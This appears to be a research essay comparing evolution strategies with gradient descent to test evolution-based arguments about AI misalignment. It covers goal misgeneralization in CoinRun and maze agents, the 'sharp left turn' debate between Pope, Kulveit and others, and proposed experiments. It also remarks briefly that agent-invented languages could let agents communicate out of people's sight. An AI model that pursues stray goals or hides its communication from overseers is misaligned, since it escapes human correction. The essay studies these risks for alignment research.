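| How much of the space of weights each solution takes up | Both methods produce coin-seeking agents about equally often | The network's design or the training levels, in the same way for both methods |
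| The correction that gradient descent calculates for each weight | ES agents go right more often, or their goals vary more between seeds | Scoring more copies per ES step narrows the gap |
| How well each solution survives random changes to the weights | ES agents favor whichever goal survives better | More noise widens the gap, and very little noise closes it |

The second row is the hardest to predict. To go for the coin, a network has to connect a small patch of the screen to its movements, while going right requires only a general tendency to move one way. An ES gets one noisy score for each copy of the network, so it may miss weak effects of that patch that gradient descent would pick up. But seeing the coin earns no extra reward when the coin is always at the end, so gradient descent's greater precision does little to favor going for the coin. Gradient descent could even strengthen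 the wrong habit faster than an ES would.

Researchers could make the third prediction more specific before training any ES agents. The 100 retrained maze agents were trained identically except for the seed, but some prefer the green line and some prefer the yellow gem. Adding random noise to their weights would show which group loses more reward in the original mazes. If the gem-seekers lose more, an ES with large noise should produce more line-seekers.

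An ES agent's goal might also drift at random after its reward stops improving. Testing versions of the agent saved at different points in training would show whether this happens.

The gap between the methods may be smaller for language models, because both copies start from the same pretrained model, and good solutions are easy to find near it. In one experiment on Countdown arithmetic puzzles, researchers made 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model with 7 billion weights and let the best copies vote on each answer. This was competitive with both GRPO and an ES. Earlier training can also determine what a model later pursues. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, and when the two training objects shared a feature, agents developed much weaker preferences for the new object's other features. If two fine-tuned language models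 have the same goal, that goal might therefore have come from pretraining.

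## Does it matter that evolution shapes a genome and not a brain?

Natural selection changes genomes, a genome builds a brain, and the brain then learns for decades. An evolution strategy (ES) that fine-tunes a language model changes the weights directly, so comparing it with gradient descent can't show what difference the extra stage of brain development and learning makes. Some critics of the arguments from evolution think this stage explains why people care so little about their genetic fitness.

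### Two levels of learning

On this account, evolution set the brain's starting wiring, the rules by which it learns, and its rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness and the pain of injury. Everything else, including a person's values, comes from what the brain learns during life. In symbols,

adult brain = Learn(Build(g), r_g, experience)

where g is the genome, Build(g) is the newborn brain and r_g is the set of innate rewards. Selection depends on how many copies of g the adult leaves behind, and it changes only g. The brain learns from r_g, and fitness appears nowhere in r_g. People therefore come to want the things that trigger their rewards and what they associate with those things, and they have no particular reason to want fitness.

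Even the forum writer who offered a proof that natural selection approximates gradient descent grants that selection mostly acts on something like training settings and reward functions, not on finished minds. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope calls human indifference to fitness an easily predicted result of this arrangement. He writes that to repeat it, an AI developer would have to build a learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the process that built it, and let it run unsupervised. One reader asked whether training models to reason at great length on hard problems already comes close to that setup.

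Agents can develop stray goals without the two-level structure of genome and brain. Gradient descent set the CoinRun agents' weights directly, with no genome involved, and they still ran past the coin. The structure also doesn't guarantee a large gap between an agent's goals and fitness, because innate rewards could track fitness closely. But it explains why the gap is so wide in humans, since nothing in a person's learning ever corrects them for neglecting fitness.

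### Retrained or deployed?

If ancient and modern humans are separate training runs, as Pope argues, human evolution provides no evidence about how a model will behave after developers freeze its weights and deploy it in new situations.

The history of contraception partly tests this. American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and within a few years millions of women who had grown up without it were taking it. Pope counts all of life as training, so he could say that their brains were still learning. But they wanted the pill before they had taken it and found it rewarding, because they understood what it did and it served desires they already had. That looks much more like a trained mind acting on its existing goals in a new situation than like a new training run.

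In a sense, evolution did deploy the rewards it shaped. Modern children have nearly the same genome as their distant ancestors, so rewards that selection tested on the savanna now operate in cities full of sweets. An AI developer would do the equivalent by testing a reward function on one set of tasks and then using it to train models on very different ones. Pope is right that most differences between ancient and modern people come from different upbringings, but people still learn from these rewards in conditions that differ from those in which selection shaped them.

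### How much a genome can hold

The human genome can hold at most 750 megabytes, since each of its 3 billion base pairs holds 2 bits. By a common estimate, the human brain has 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells). Storing one bit per synapse would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times what the genome can hold.

One bit is also too little to record which two cells a synapse connects. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that a list of the connections in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would take up about 260 terabytes. That is roughly 350,000 times the genome's capacity (SciTechDaily quotes 400,000). The genome must therefore contain general rules for wiring the cortex instead of a list of connections.

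A genome can in principle specify a whole brain, but only if the brain is very small. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, and a table of every possible connection between them would take about 90,000 bits, plus some more to record the strengths of the connections. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

### How fast selection can add information

Biologists have also tried to calculate how quickly selection can add useful information to a genome. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995), Robert Worden concluded that the rate for any part of an organism is typically "a small fraction of a bit per generation", even with sexual reproduction. He restated this result in a 2022 postscript.

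The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer with a simple model. Each genome has G positions, each either right or wrong, and its fitness is the number that are right. Parents produce twice as many offspring as can survive, and the fitter half live.

Without sex, each child is a copy of one parent with a few mutations. Choosing the better of two children is a single yes-or-no decision, so a lineage gains at most about one bit of information per generation.

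With sex, a child takes each position at random from one parent or the other. Suppose half the positions in a well-mixed population are right. The number of right positions then varies between children with a standard deviation of

√(G × ½ × ½) = ½√G

Removing the less fit half of the children raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. If G is 10,000, the standard deviation is 50 and the average child gains 40 right positions in one generation. MacKay concluded that selection with sex can add around √G bits of information per generation, which would be 10,000 bits for a genome with 100 million positions that matter. Sex makes this possible by combining the results of selection on many individuals, while an asexual lineage benefits only from selection on its own members.

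MacKay's model is generous to evolution, because every position contributes to fitness separately and equally. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies between individuals, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. When selection is weak, C is about V/(2 ln 2), where V is the variance in relative fitness. For example, a sexual population of 10,000 with a variance of 0.1 could gain at most about 1,400 bits per generation, though real populations may gain far less.

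Hledík and colleagues also explain why the older limits were so strict. Strong selection on a single gene mostly makes a good variant spread faster, which adds little information if the variant would have won anyway. Weak selection on many genes at once adds information much more efficiently.

The same point applies to keeping information that selection has already added. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky took the limit to be 1 bit per generation. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million per generation, and selection has to remove the errors. From this, according to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, he inferred that at most 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes, could stay meaningful. An addendum to his essay reports that simulations did not match the limit. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, with 1,000 genes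 under weak selection, a given amount of selection preserved about 50 times as much information as their formula for strong selection would give.

Yudkowsky and Soares's more recent figure of a few bits per generation therefore looks too low for a large population that reproduces sexually. But the two-level account doesn't depend on the rate. Even at 10,000 bits per generation, specifying every connection in the cortex would take about 200 billion generations, and the genome couldn't store that much information.

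### Why an ES leaves this out

An ES on a language model has no such bottleneck, and the model goes through nothing like a childhood between a change to its weights and its score. The reward selects directly among changes to the weights that produce the answers.

Restricting the noise to a few directions or a small adapter would limit what the ES can change, but it would still be editing a model that has already been trained. To reproduce how evolution shapes humans, a program must change something that shapes a learner, let the learner train, and then pass on only the original change. Researchers have built the parts of this setup separately, mostly in small networks.

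### Growing a network from a small code

Shuvaev and colleagues studied the bottleneck by using a small network to generate a large one. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely modeled on the molecules that help real nerve cells recognize each other. The small "genomic" network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the large network. The labels can be short, since 34 binary digits are enough to give each of 10 billion neurons its own.

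To find a good code, the researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and then used the small network to generate a new large network. They repeated this 500 times. The table shows how well the generated networks classified new images before any further training. A network with random weights would score 10% on either task.

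| Task | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Color photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy at birth fell to chance. The code had therefore encoded how the connections were arranged, not just how strong they typically were.

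These results complicate the two-level account. If a code hundreds of times smaller than a network can give it most of its skill before any training, a bottleneck doesn't by itself mean that most skill is learned. That helps the case of psychologists who think much of the human mind is innate. But the compression in these experiments was far milder than the genome's, and the ability to recognize digits is much simpler to encode than a desire for something abstract.

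The bottleneck also affected how quickly the networks learned new tasks. A code for the photograph task helped networks learn to read house numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, networks with the generated layer reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the new data, compared with 4.8 for networks with a direct copy of the trained weights. But a code for handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognize clothes.

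The result most relevant to goals came from a simulated cheetah that earned reward for running forward. Networks that started from random weights often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running normally. Networks generated from a code about a fifth of the network's size ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the generated networks adapted much faster than direct copies of trained networks, which first had to unlearn their odd ways of moving.

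This is suggestive, but the networks had only about 6,000 weights and the learning curves come from four runs. The result fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a small genome favors simple solutions. But a simple solution may be the wrong one. In the maze where every door is red, a small code might favor chasing red things over seeking doors, because recognizing a door takes more information.

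This experiment trained both networks with gradient descent and used no evolution. The code absorbed what each large network had learned, as if children inherited their parents' skills. The effect on the cheetah therefore came from the bottleneck, not from random search. HyperNEAT does evolve a code of this kind, but Nisioti and colleagues point out that such codes can be hard to optimize because changes to the code can affect performance chaotically.

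### Evolved rewards and learning rules

Other experiments let an outer process set what a learner finds rewarding. David Ackley and Michael Littman did this in 1991 with simulated creatures that looked for food and avoided predators. Each creature inherited a fixed network that rated its situation and a second network that chose its actions, which learned during life to get better ratings. Populations with both evolution and learning survived better than those with only one. But once useful behavior became innate, creatures could survive even if their inherited ratings were bad, so those ratings could drift.

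In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto searched through many reward functions to find which would produce the fittest learners. Their agent lived in a small grid with two boxes, and its fitness was the number of times it ate. In one version, the boxes contained no food until halfway through the agent's life. The best reward functions rewarded the agent for opening boxes even before they contained food, because it would then already know how to open them when food appeared.

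This considerably strengthens the two-level account. In the box experiment, a thorough search with a clear criterion still chose a reward that differed from the criterion, because a learner with a limited lifetime does better when it is rewarded for useful intermediate steps. An agent trained this way would keep opening boxes even if food never came. Some of the gap between human desires and fitness, often described as evolution's failure to install fitness as a goal, may therefore be good design for the environment in which those desires evolved.

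An ES has also evolved learning rules. In *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), Rein Houthooft and colleagues used one to evolve a loss function, the quantity that a learner reduces by gradient descent. A simulated four-legged robot used that loss to learn to walk to a target, which was always on one side during evolution. When the researchers put the target on the other side, new learners trained with the evolved loss still learned to reach it. With a competing method, which used a network whose weights were fixed after training, the robot kept walking in the old direction. This supports Pope's distinction, since fresh training with an inherited learning rule gave a different result from deploying a fixed network.

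### The Baldwin effect

Learning during life can also change what evolution makes innate. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that when a learned behavior helps animals survive, selection favors those that learn it fastest, until their descendants hardly need to learn it at all. The descendants don't inherit what their parents learned, though it can look as if they do.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave the standard demonstration in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each of 1,000 simulated organisms had 20 switches, and only one of the roughly one million possible settings was any use. A gene could fix a switch in the right position, fix it in the wrong position, or leave it open. During its life, an organism tried up to 1,000 random settings of its open switches and stopped if it found the right combination. Its chance of becoming a parent was proportional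 to

1 + 19n/1000

where n is the number of tries it had left. An organism that succeeded after 100 tries scored 18.1, while one that never succeeded scored 1.

Without learning, an organism with 19 switches right does no better than one with none right, so selection can't favor partial solutions and the perfect combination has to appear by luck. If organisms can learn, those with many switches right and the rest open find the combination quickly and leave more offspring. Learning turns an isolated spike in fitness into a hill, much as the noise in an ES does by averaging over nearby models. In the simulation, genes for wrong settings quickly disappeared.

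But many switches stayed open. An organism with two open switches needs about four tries, so it scores about 19.92, while one born with every switch right scores 20. That difference is too small for selection to act on strongly. When learning is quick and reliable, selection only weakly favors making the result innate.

In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018), Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues extended the idea to modern networks. Their evolutionary algorithm selected starting weights and learning settings by how well each network performed after brief gradient training, but it did not pass on the trained weights. The evolved networks could learn new tasks from a few examples.

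The Baldwin effect can make people better at what their rewards already lead them to learn, but it gives selection no easy way to add a goal that learning never reaches, such as fitness itself. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning and evolution had the same target, and the organisms could recognize success and stop searching when they found the right setting. A person learning from taste and pain gets no comparable signal when their genes become more common.

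### A version for language models

Researchers could build the same two levels with a language model. An ES would control a short list of numbers, g, and gradient descent would do the rest. In one version, g sets a small adapter attached to the model before it learns, which corresponds to innate wiring. In another, g sets the rewards the model learns from. One step of the second version would work as follows:

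1. The program makes 30 randomly changed copies of g. Each copy defines a reward function based on features that are easy to detect, such as an answer's length or whether it ends in a number.
2. For each copy, it takes the original model and trains it with GRPO, using only that reward.
3. It scores each trained model on what the experimenters actually want, such as correct answers. The models never receive this score during training.
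4. It discards all the trained weights and moves g toward the copies whose models scored well.

This would take a lot of compute, since 100 steps would require 3,000 separate training runs, but short runs on a small model could make it practical. The adapter version works the same way, except that every model learns from the same fixed reward and gradient descent does not update the adapter. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses either version and then tests what goals the models learned.

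The reward version would also allow a direct test of Pope's argument. After evolving a reward function, researchers could change the tasks so that the rewarded features no longer go with correct answers. They could then give the new tasks to an already trained model with its weights frozen, as in deployment, and separately train the original model on the new tasks with the same evolved reward, which matches Pope's description of modern people. If the frozen model still favors correct answers while the retrained one favors the rewarded features, the human gap probably comes more from relearning than from a finished mind failing in new surroundings.

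The researchers would have to choose the features carefully, because if g can express "the answer is correct", the ES will probably find that reward and the gap will close. They could start with a few crude features and gradually add better ones, to see how much a reward must be able to express before the trained models pursue the intended goal. They would also need to check that the inner training matters. Pope cites a well-known two-level method whose inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computation than its outer loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance.

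A pretrained model is also a poor stand-in for a newborn, because it already has most of the concepts it will use. The inner learner might pursue correct answers because of habits from pretraining, regardless of what g rewards. Starting with a small, untrained network would avoid this, but the result would be less informative about language models.

Pope thinks developers have little reason to train AI this way, because it would waste most of the computation on a loop that discards its results. If he is right, the experiment would mainly explain the human case. But Charlie Steiner, in an answer on *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, suggests that future systems may do much more learning of their own within a larger training process, and that evolution might then be a better analogy than a single human lifetime.

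## Can evolutionary training show why human abilities jumped?

Training models with an evolution strategy (ES) can't settle why human abilities jumped. Pope attributes the jump to culture, which let people keep what earlier generations had learned, and replacing gradient descent with an ES doesn't change how much a model keeps. Other experiments vary this by letting AI agents pass on what they learn. ES training can show, more narrowly, whether a random search makes abilities rise suddenly.

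### Pope's calculation

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope estimates how much learning death used to destroy. He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

If culture preserves only one update in 10,000, it preserves about 126,000 updates per generation. Over the same period, natural selection makes one update to the genome. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

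The multiplication is right, but it counts one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks this assumption favors evolution, because a brain update probably stores information better. But if each surviving brain update is worth one bit and selection adds 1,400 to 10,000 bits per generation, the range from Hledík's limit and MacKay's model, culture would be only 13 to 90 times as fast as selection.

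The share that survives is also a guess. If it were one in a million, culture would preserve about 1,260 updates per generation and might have no advantage. Only new knowledge should count, because a child who learns to make the same stone axe as her parents replaces knowledge that will be lost when they die but doesn't add any.

Culture clearly changes faster than genes, whatever the exact ratio. People went from the first farms to the Moon in about 12,000 years, or 600 generations, while their brains changed little. But the calculation doesn't explain why culture sped up when it did, which is the question most relevant to predicting a jump in AI.

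### Other animals have culture too

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, argues in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* that Pope gets the history wrong. Many animals pass on information without genes: the young copy their parents, mothers influence their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which should help it imitate. If passing on more learning was so valuable, it is strange that animals had ways to do so but did not evolve to make much more use of them.

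Kulveit suggests that our ancestors may have had plenty of capacity to pass on information but nothing important enough to use it for. He imagines a world where repeating a particular 128-bit string lets a human ancestor cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Abilities would jump as soon as someone discovered the string, with no change in how much information people could pass on. Culture may have begun in a similar way and then become a second evolutionary search, which found fire, language and trade. Kulveit doesn't claim to know that this happened, but he argues that Pope's conclusion requires knowledge of the mechanism that nobody has.

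One commenter replied that animals can't pass on general knowledge without symbolic language, and that culture takes off only when more knowledge is passed on than is lost through death. Kulveit answered that symbolic language is the kind of invention that could arrive suddenly.

A simple model shows how both could be right. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction r of everything it knows. Then

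knowledge of the next generation = r × knowledge of this one + 1

and the total levels off at 1/(1 − r). With r = 0.5 it stops at 2 units, with 0.9 at 10, and with 0.99 at 100. So a species can have culture for a very long time without accumulating much. Now suppose that knowledge also helps people make discoveries, so each existing unit leads to another 0.05 units. With r = 0.9 the total still levels off, at 20. With r = 0.96 it grows without limit.

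In this model, the existence of culture in other animals doesn't count against Pope's argument, because those animals may be below the threshold. But a small improvement is enough to cross the threshold, so it is harder to rule out a similar one in AI just by showing that no huge amount of learning is being wasted.

The timing also fits poorly with a simple version of Pope's account. Another commenter pointed out that *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all of that time. Farming then began independently in several places. If culture caused the jump, it either took thousands of generations or needed something else as well.

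### Could AI have a bottleneck of its own?

Pope argues that AI development doesn't waste a comparable amount of learning, so a sudden change would have little to recover. Developers train new models from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing everything they learned would save little.

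He still thinks AI progress could become very fast if AIs do AI research or gather new data to train themselves on. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that both look a lot like culture, since people also work out how to train others, and they create lessons for their children. So AI might find a bottleneck of its own to remove, and Mowshowitz thought the result would be a sharp enough turn.

Pope replied that the resemblance is weak for AI research and moderate for gathering data. He doesn't expect either to lead to a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Fast progress alone is also not enough for a sharp left turn, which requires that alignment fail as abilities rise. One commenter applied the argument to the whole industry, where companies train new models and copy whichever methods do best. Pope answered that no developer is likely to get 100,000 times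 more computing power than its predecessors. The commenter pointed out that a better algorithm could cause a jump without more computing power. Pope agreed that this was more plausible, but said the mechanism would be different from the one behind the jump in human abilities.

Pope's deeper reply was that the human jump supports a general tendency toward jumps only if the jump would have been less likely without that tendency. He thinks culture made the jump almost certain either way, so it is no evidence about AI. Kulveit's doubts weaken this conclusion but don't reverse it. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident in a general tendency that would make the human jump certain, and thinks the jump had a 70% chance of happening without it. The jump should then raise their confidence to 1/(1 + 0.7), or about 59%, so it is weak evidence for the tendency.

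Kulveit also doubts that AI training wastes so little of what is learned. When a user explained something new to GPT-4, the information was unavailable in a new chat, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Developers can preserve some of this learning by training later models on some conversations, but it is hard to say how much they could gain by preserving the rest.

### What would count as a jump?

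A steep rise on the task a model is training for isn't enough. The argument from speed predicts gains in many fields that training didn't target. A reasonable test is whether many untrained skills rise together by more than the reward predicts:

unexplained gain = average rise in untrained skills − b × rise in reward

Here b is how much the untrained skills usually rose per point of reward earlier in training. If b is 0.3 and the reward rises by 2 points between two saved versions of a model, the untrained skills should rise by about 0.6 points. If twenty of them instead rise by an average of 8 points, and this also happens in other runs, that is a jump. Researchers should also check how many skills improved, because one skill rising by 160 points while the other nineteen stay flat gives the same average but isn't a jump.

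### How scoring can fake one

A test that gives no partial credit can make smooth progress look sudden. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of solving the whole problem goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. Scoring the individual steps would show the smooth improvement.

All-or-nothing rewards can also hold up training itself. An ES learns by comparing copies of the model, so it learns nothing when they all get the same score. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculated how often this happens in a version that tests copies in pairs with opposite noise. If both solve the same number of problems, the pair gives no signal. The chance of such a tie is roughly

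q ≈ 1 / √(4πB p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

where B is the number of problems, p is the model's accuracy, and ρ measures how strongly the two copies tend to succeed on the same problems. With N pairs, the chance that every pair ties is q^N.

For a model with 1.5 billion weights answering 16 school mathematics problems, the formula gives a tie rate of 0.186, and the measured rate was 0.19. Two pairs would therefore both tie in only about 3.6% of steps. Ties become much more common as accuracy approaches zero, though the formula is less reliable there.

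At very low accuracy, the reward can plateau for a long time. Suppose a model solves one problem in a million, and 30 copies each answer 200 problems per step. At least one copy would succeed in only about 0.6% of steps, or about once every 170 steps. In the other steps every copy scores zero, so the ES has no information about which direction to move. If successes eventually become frequent enough to compare, the reward may climb quickly. On a graph this would look like a sudden new ability, but it would come from the scoring. Giving partial credit should shorten the plateau or remove it. The probability the model assigns to the correct answer is an even finer measure, because two copies almost never have exactly the same value.

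Flat curves can have causes other than ties. Cho and Han found that a model with 0.5 billion weights didn't improve on school mathematics with two pairs, and they attribute this to its low starting accuracy. But the model already solved about 31% of the problems, and only 16.5% of pairs tied, so having too few copies may be a better explanation. When Ba and colleagues trained a model of the same size on the same kind of problem with 8 copies, its average reward fell from 0.478 after 100 steps to 0.442 after 300. With 64 copies, it rose from 0.509 to 0.529.

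Standardizing the scores can cause sudden collapses too. With only two pairs, it turns even a tiny difference between them into a full-sized step. In every model and task that Cho and Han tried, accuracy then fell toward zero, sometimes after a brief rise. Without standardization, the same setup never collapsed.

### What ES training curves look like

The published results show no sign of a jump. Hoy and colleagues tested models after 100 and 300 ES steps. Most of the improvement came in the first 100 steps on Countdown (94%), mathematics (87%) and yes-or-no reading questions (80%). Progress was fairly steady in chemistry, where accuracy rose by 4.7 points in the first 100 steps and then by about 4.2 points per 100 steps.

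Two measurements could miss a sudden rise between them, but another test makes a hidden threshold less likely. Accuracy on the task improved gradually as the researchers moved the original model's weights in a straight line toward the ES-trained weights.

The rewards that Ba and colleagues reported also changed slowly. For a model with 3 billion weights, trained with 64 copies per step, the average reward was 0.896 after 100 steps, 0.899 after 200 and 0.903 after 300. However, each figure is a running average over roughly the last 100 steps, which would blur a sudden change.

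Effects on untrained skills were small and uneven. In Hoy and colleagues' sequence of tasks, chemistry improved early, and mathematics scores rose by about 3 points after Countdown training. But accuracy on the reading questions dipped slightly before the model was trained on them, and MMLU scores fell after every stage. A general jump would have raised most of these scores together.

Llama-3.2-3B came closest to a broad gain in Ba and colleagues' experiments. After ES training on school mathematics, it improved by 3.9 points on that task and by 1.3 to 2.6 points on four of the five other tasks, but got slightly worse at the fifth, programming. GRPO produced a similar pattern, with somewhat larger gains on most tasks. Neither result looks like a jump, and their similarity suggests that random search didn't cause the broad improvement.

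### New abilities or old ones?

An ES might still add new abilities gradually. Hayes and colleagues looked for new abilities by giving models many attempts at each mathematics problem. They counted the problems a model could solve only after training and the problems it could solve only before. The table compares an ES-trained model with a published model that another group trained with reinforcement learning (RL). Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

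| Test | Gained by ES | Gained by RL | Lost by ES | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |
| Total | 84 | 52 | 24 | 106 |

The ES model gained more problems than it lost, while the RL model lost twice as many as it gained. On more than a quarter of the problems it lost, the RL model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. The ES model's wrong answers were more varied. None of the original models tested overtook its ES version, even with 128 attempts.

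Ba and colleagues found that in 15 of 18 comparisons, models did worse after GRPO than before it with both 16 and 32 attempts. They also trained models with an ES and then GRPO, for the same total number of steps. On hard mathematics, this combination had the best average with 32 attempts (79.2%) and kept most of GRPO's advantage on single answers.

Differences among the changed copies of a model offer a partial explanation, because varied copies together solve more problems than identical copies with the same average success rate. Suppose one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time. If each answers once, there is a 91% chance that at least one answer is correct. Two answers from a single model that succeeds half the time have only a 75% chance of including a correct one. However, the averaged model that an evolution strategy (ES) keeps has this advantage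 only under further conditions.

Hayes and colleagues describe the gains as new knowledge, but they could be old abilities that became more reliable. If the original model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, it has an 88% chance of failing 128 times in a row. If training raises its success rate to 2%, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 tries. The problem would look newly solvable, even though the model could already solve it and had only become twenty times more likely to do so. Some gains and losses would appear even if researchers tested the same model twice, so a second set of answers from the original model would be a useful control.

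Results on Countdown puzzles suggest that much of what an ES improves was already in the model. In Ba and colleagues' tests, a model with 1.5 billion weights that had never trained on the puzzles solved 7.5% of them with one attempt at each and 56.9% with 32. An ES that raises the one-attempt score could be making the model produce solutions it could already find more often. This fits the view that pretraining puts a model's weights close to those of many specialist models, which are therefore easy to reach.

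Human culture accumulated abilities over generations. No Stone Age person could have built a rocket, even with thousands of attempts. If fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, it is a poor way to study that accumulation, whichever optimizer is used.

### Agents that learn from earlier agents

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tested accumulation more directly. They require a chain of learners to beat one learner with the same total experience. With G generations that each train for T steps, the condition is

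reward of generation G after its own T steps > reward of one learner after G × T steps

In one version, the agents in each generation started with random weights but could watch the best agent from the previous generation. Training gradually lowered the chance of seeing that agent from 100% to zero, so the new agents eventually had to act alone. They received no specific reward for copying.

The tasks were to learn a hidden sequence of digits, to visit goals in a hidden order, and to find a short route between cities. On the digit task, agents that had learned from one earlier generation did better than a single learner trained for as long as five generations. Chains of generations also did better than long single runs on the other two tasks, though on the route task they improved little after two generations.

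In another version, the weights stayed fixed and agents learned only through their short-term memory. Improvements also accumulated across generations in this version, but agents first had to practice learning from an expert. On the digit task, when the expert was too accurate, agents came to rely on copying, and later generations improved less.

Part of the chains' advantage may have come from starting over. A single learner tends to settle too early on whatever it learns first. Cook and colleagues found that resetting the last layers of that learner's network also helped, but combining resets with culture worked best.

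Recent results with language model agents are more mixed. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) compared two ways of learning in 56 small worlds with hidden rules. A single agent played each world eight times and remembered everything, while in a chain, eight agents played once each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, losing 19% to 48% of what an agent gained from full memory. By the end, the chain had reached about the level of a single agent after four plays.

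Handing over the complete record removed the loss, so changing agents did not itself cause it. Most of the loss came from writing notes based on earlier notes. When the writer could see the full record but could still leave only 300 characters, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest. An agent can't pass on a rule it hasn't worked out, and each summary loses evidence that might have revealed the rule to a later agent. This supports Pope's claim that transmission can be a bottleneck, but the loss is far smaller than the 9,999 parts in 10,000 he allows for in humans.

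Chains can still improve with limited messages. In *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), ten simulated players learned unfamiliar video games in turn, with two lives each, and passed on written advice. Performance rose over the generations, with some setbacks. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated society of language model agents, accumulation stalled when agents could no longer see what earlier ones had made.

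To support the culture explanation, an experiment also has to separate the effect of inheritance from the effect of extra attempts. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave the model Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run that kept all its work or as six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run did better than the best of the six. *AgentGA* (2026) found that a single agent beat an average of 61.2% of human entrants in data competitions. Several agents with selection but no inheritance beat 65.8%, and agents that also inherited their parents' work beat 71.1%. The gain from inheritance could be chance, because its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 12.3 points.

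How much inheritance helps also depends on what the learners can already do. *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, found that an inherited library of skills helped most when a model succeeded sometimes but not reliably. Weak models saved few useful skills, and strong models had little room to improve. The agents also inherited wrong beliefs.

Kulveit's suggestion that language was the missing ingredient also has some support. In *GlossoGen* (2026), strong models invented languages that weaker models could learn but couldn't have created. One invention can therefore expand what later agents can do without changing their weights. Invented languages could also let agents communicate in ways people can't monitor.

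### Why changing the optimizer doesn't test this

All of these experiments vary what one learner passes on to the next. Cook and colleagues trained both the chains and the single learners with the same gradient method, PPO, so the optimizer can't explain why their results differed. Comparing an ES with GRPO changes the optimizer but not whether learning is passed on, because both methods carry the current weights from each step to the next and so keep what training has added.

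Neither possible result of that comparison would settle the dispute about culture. If both methods produced smooth curves, as Pope would expect, Soares could still say that the models weren't yet general enough to jump. If only the ES produced a jump, the cause might be its random search or the way it scores copies, but it couldn't be culture, because neither model had any.

The generational experiments come closer, but they haven't reproduced the human pattern either. They mostly show steady improvement on one kind of task, in chains that could pass on learning from the start. Pope's explanation predicts that progress should speed up across many skills when learners that previously passed on nothing begin to pass on some of what they learn.

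## What experiment would separate the differences?

An evolution strategy (ES) differs from GRPO in several ways at once, yet it lacks most of the distinctive features of natural selection. A better experiment would train the same kind of network with a series of methods, each adding one feature of evolution to the previous one. If the networks' goals start to change when a feature is added, that feature is the likely cause.

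The table lists seven arms, each a group of runs that train the same way. All seven arms could use the mazes where every door is red.

| Arm | What it adds | What a comparison with the previous arm isolates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gradient training | Nothing | (Baseline) |
| 2. Gradients with weight noise | A random change to every weight after each step | Random drift |
| 3. ES with small σ | Scores of changed copies in place of a calculated gradient | Trial and error instead of calculation |
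| 4. ES with large σ | Copies that lie farther from the current network | A preference for solutions that survive changes to the weights |
| 5. Genetic algorithm with recombination | Parents that survive intact and mix their weights | Competing lineages instead of an average |
| 6. Compressed genome with an inner learner | A short code that builds a network, which then learns | Shaping a learner instead of setting its weights |
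| 7. The same, with transmission | Learners that can watch the previous generation | Culture |

After training, the experimenters would test each network in mazes with blue doors and other red objects. The main result for each arm is its misgeneralization rate, the share of competent networks (those that reach either kind of object) that go to the red objects.

### Drift and smoothing

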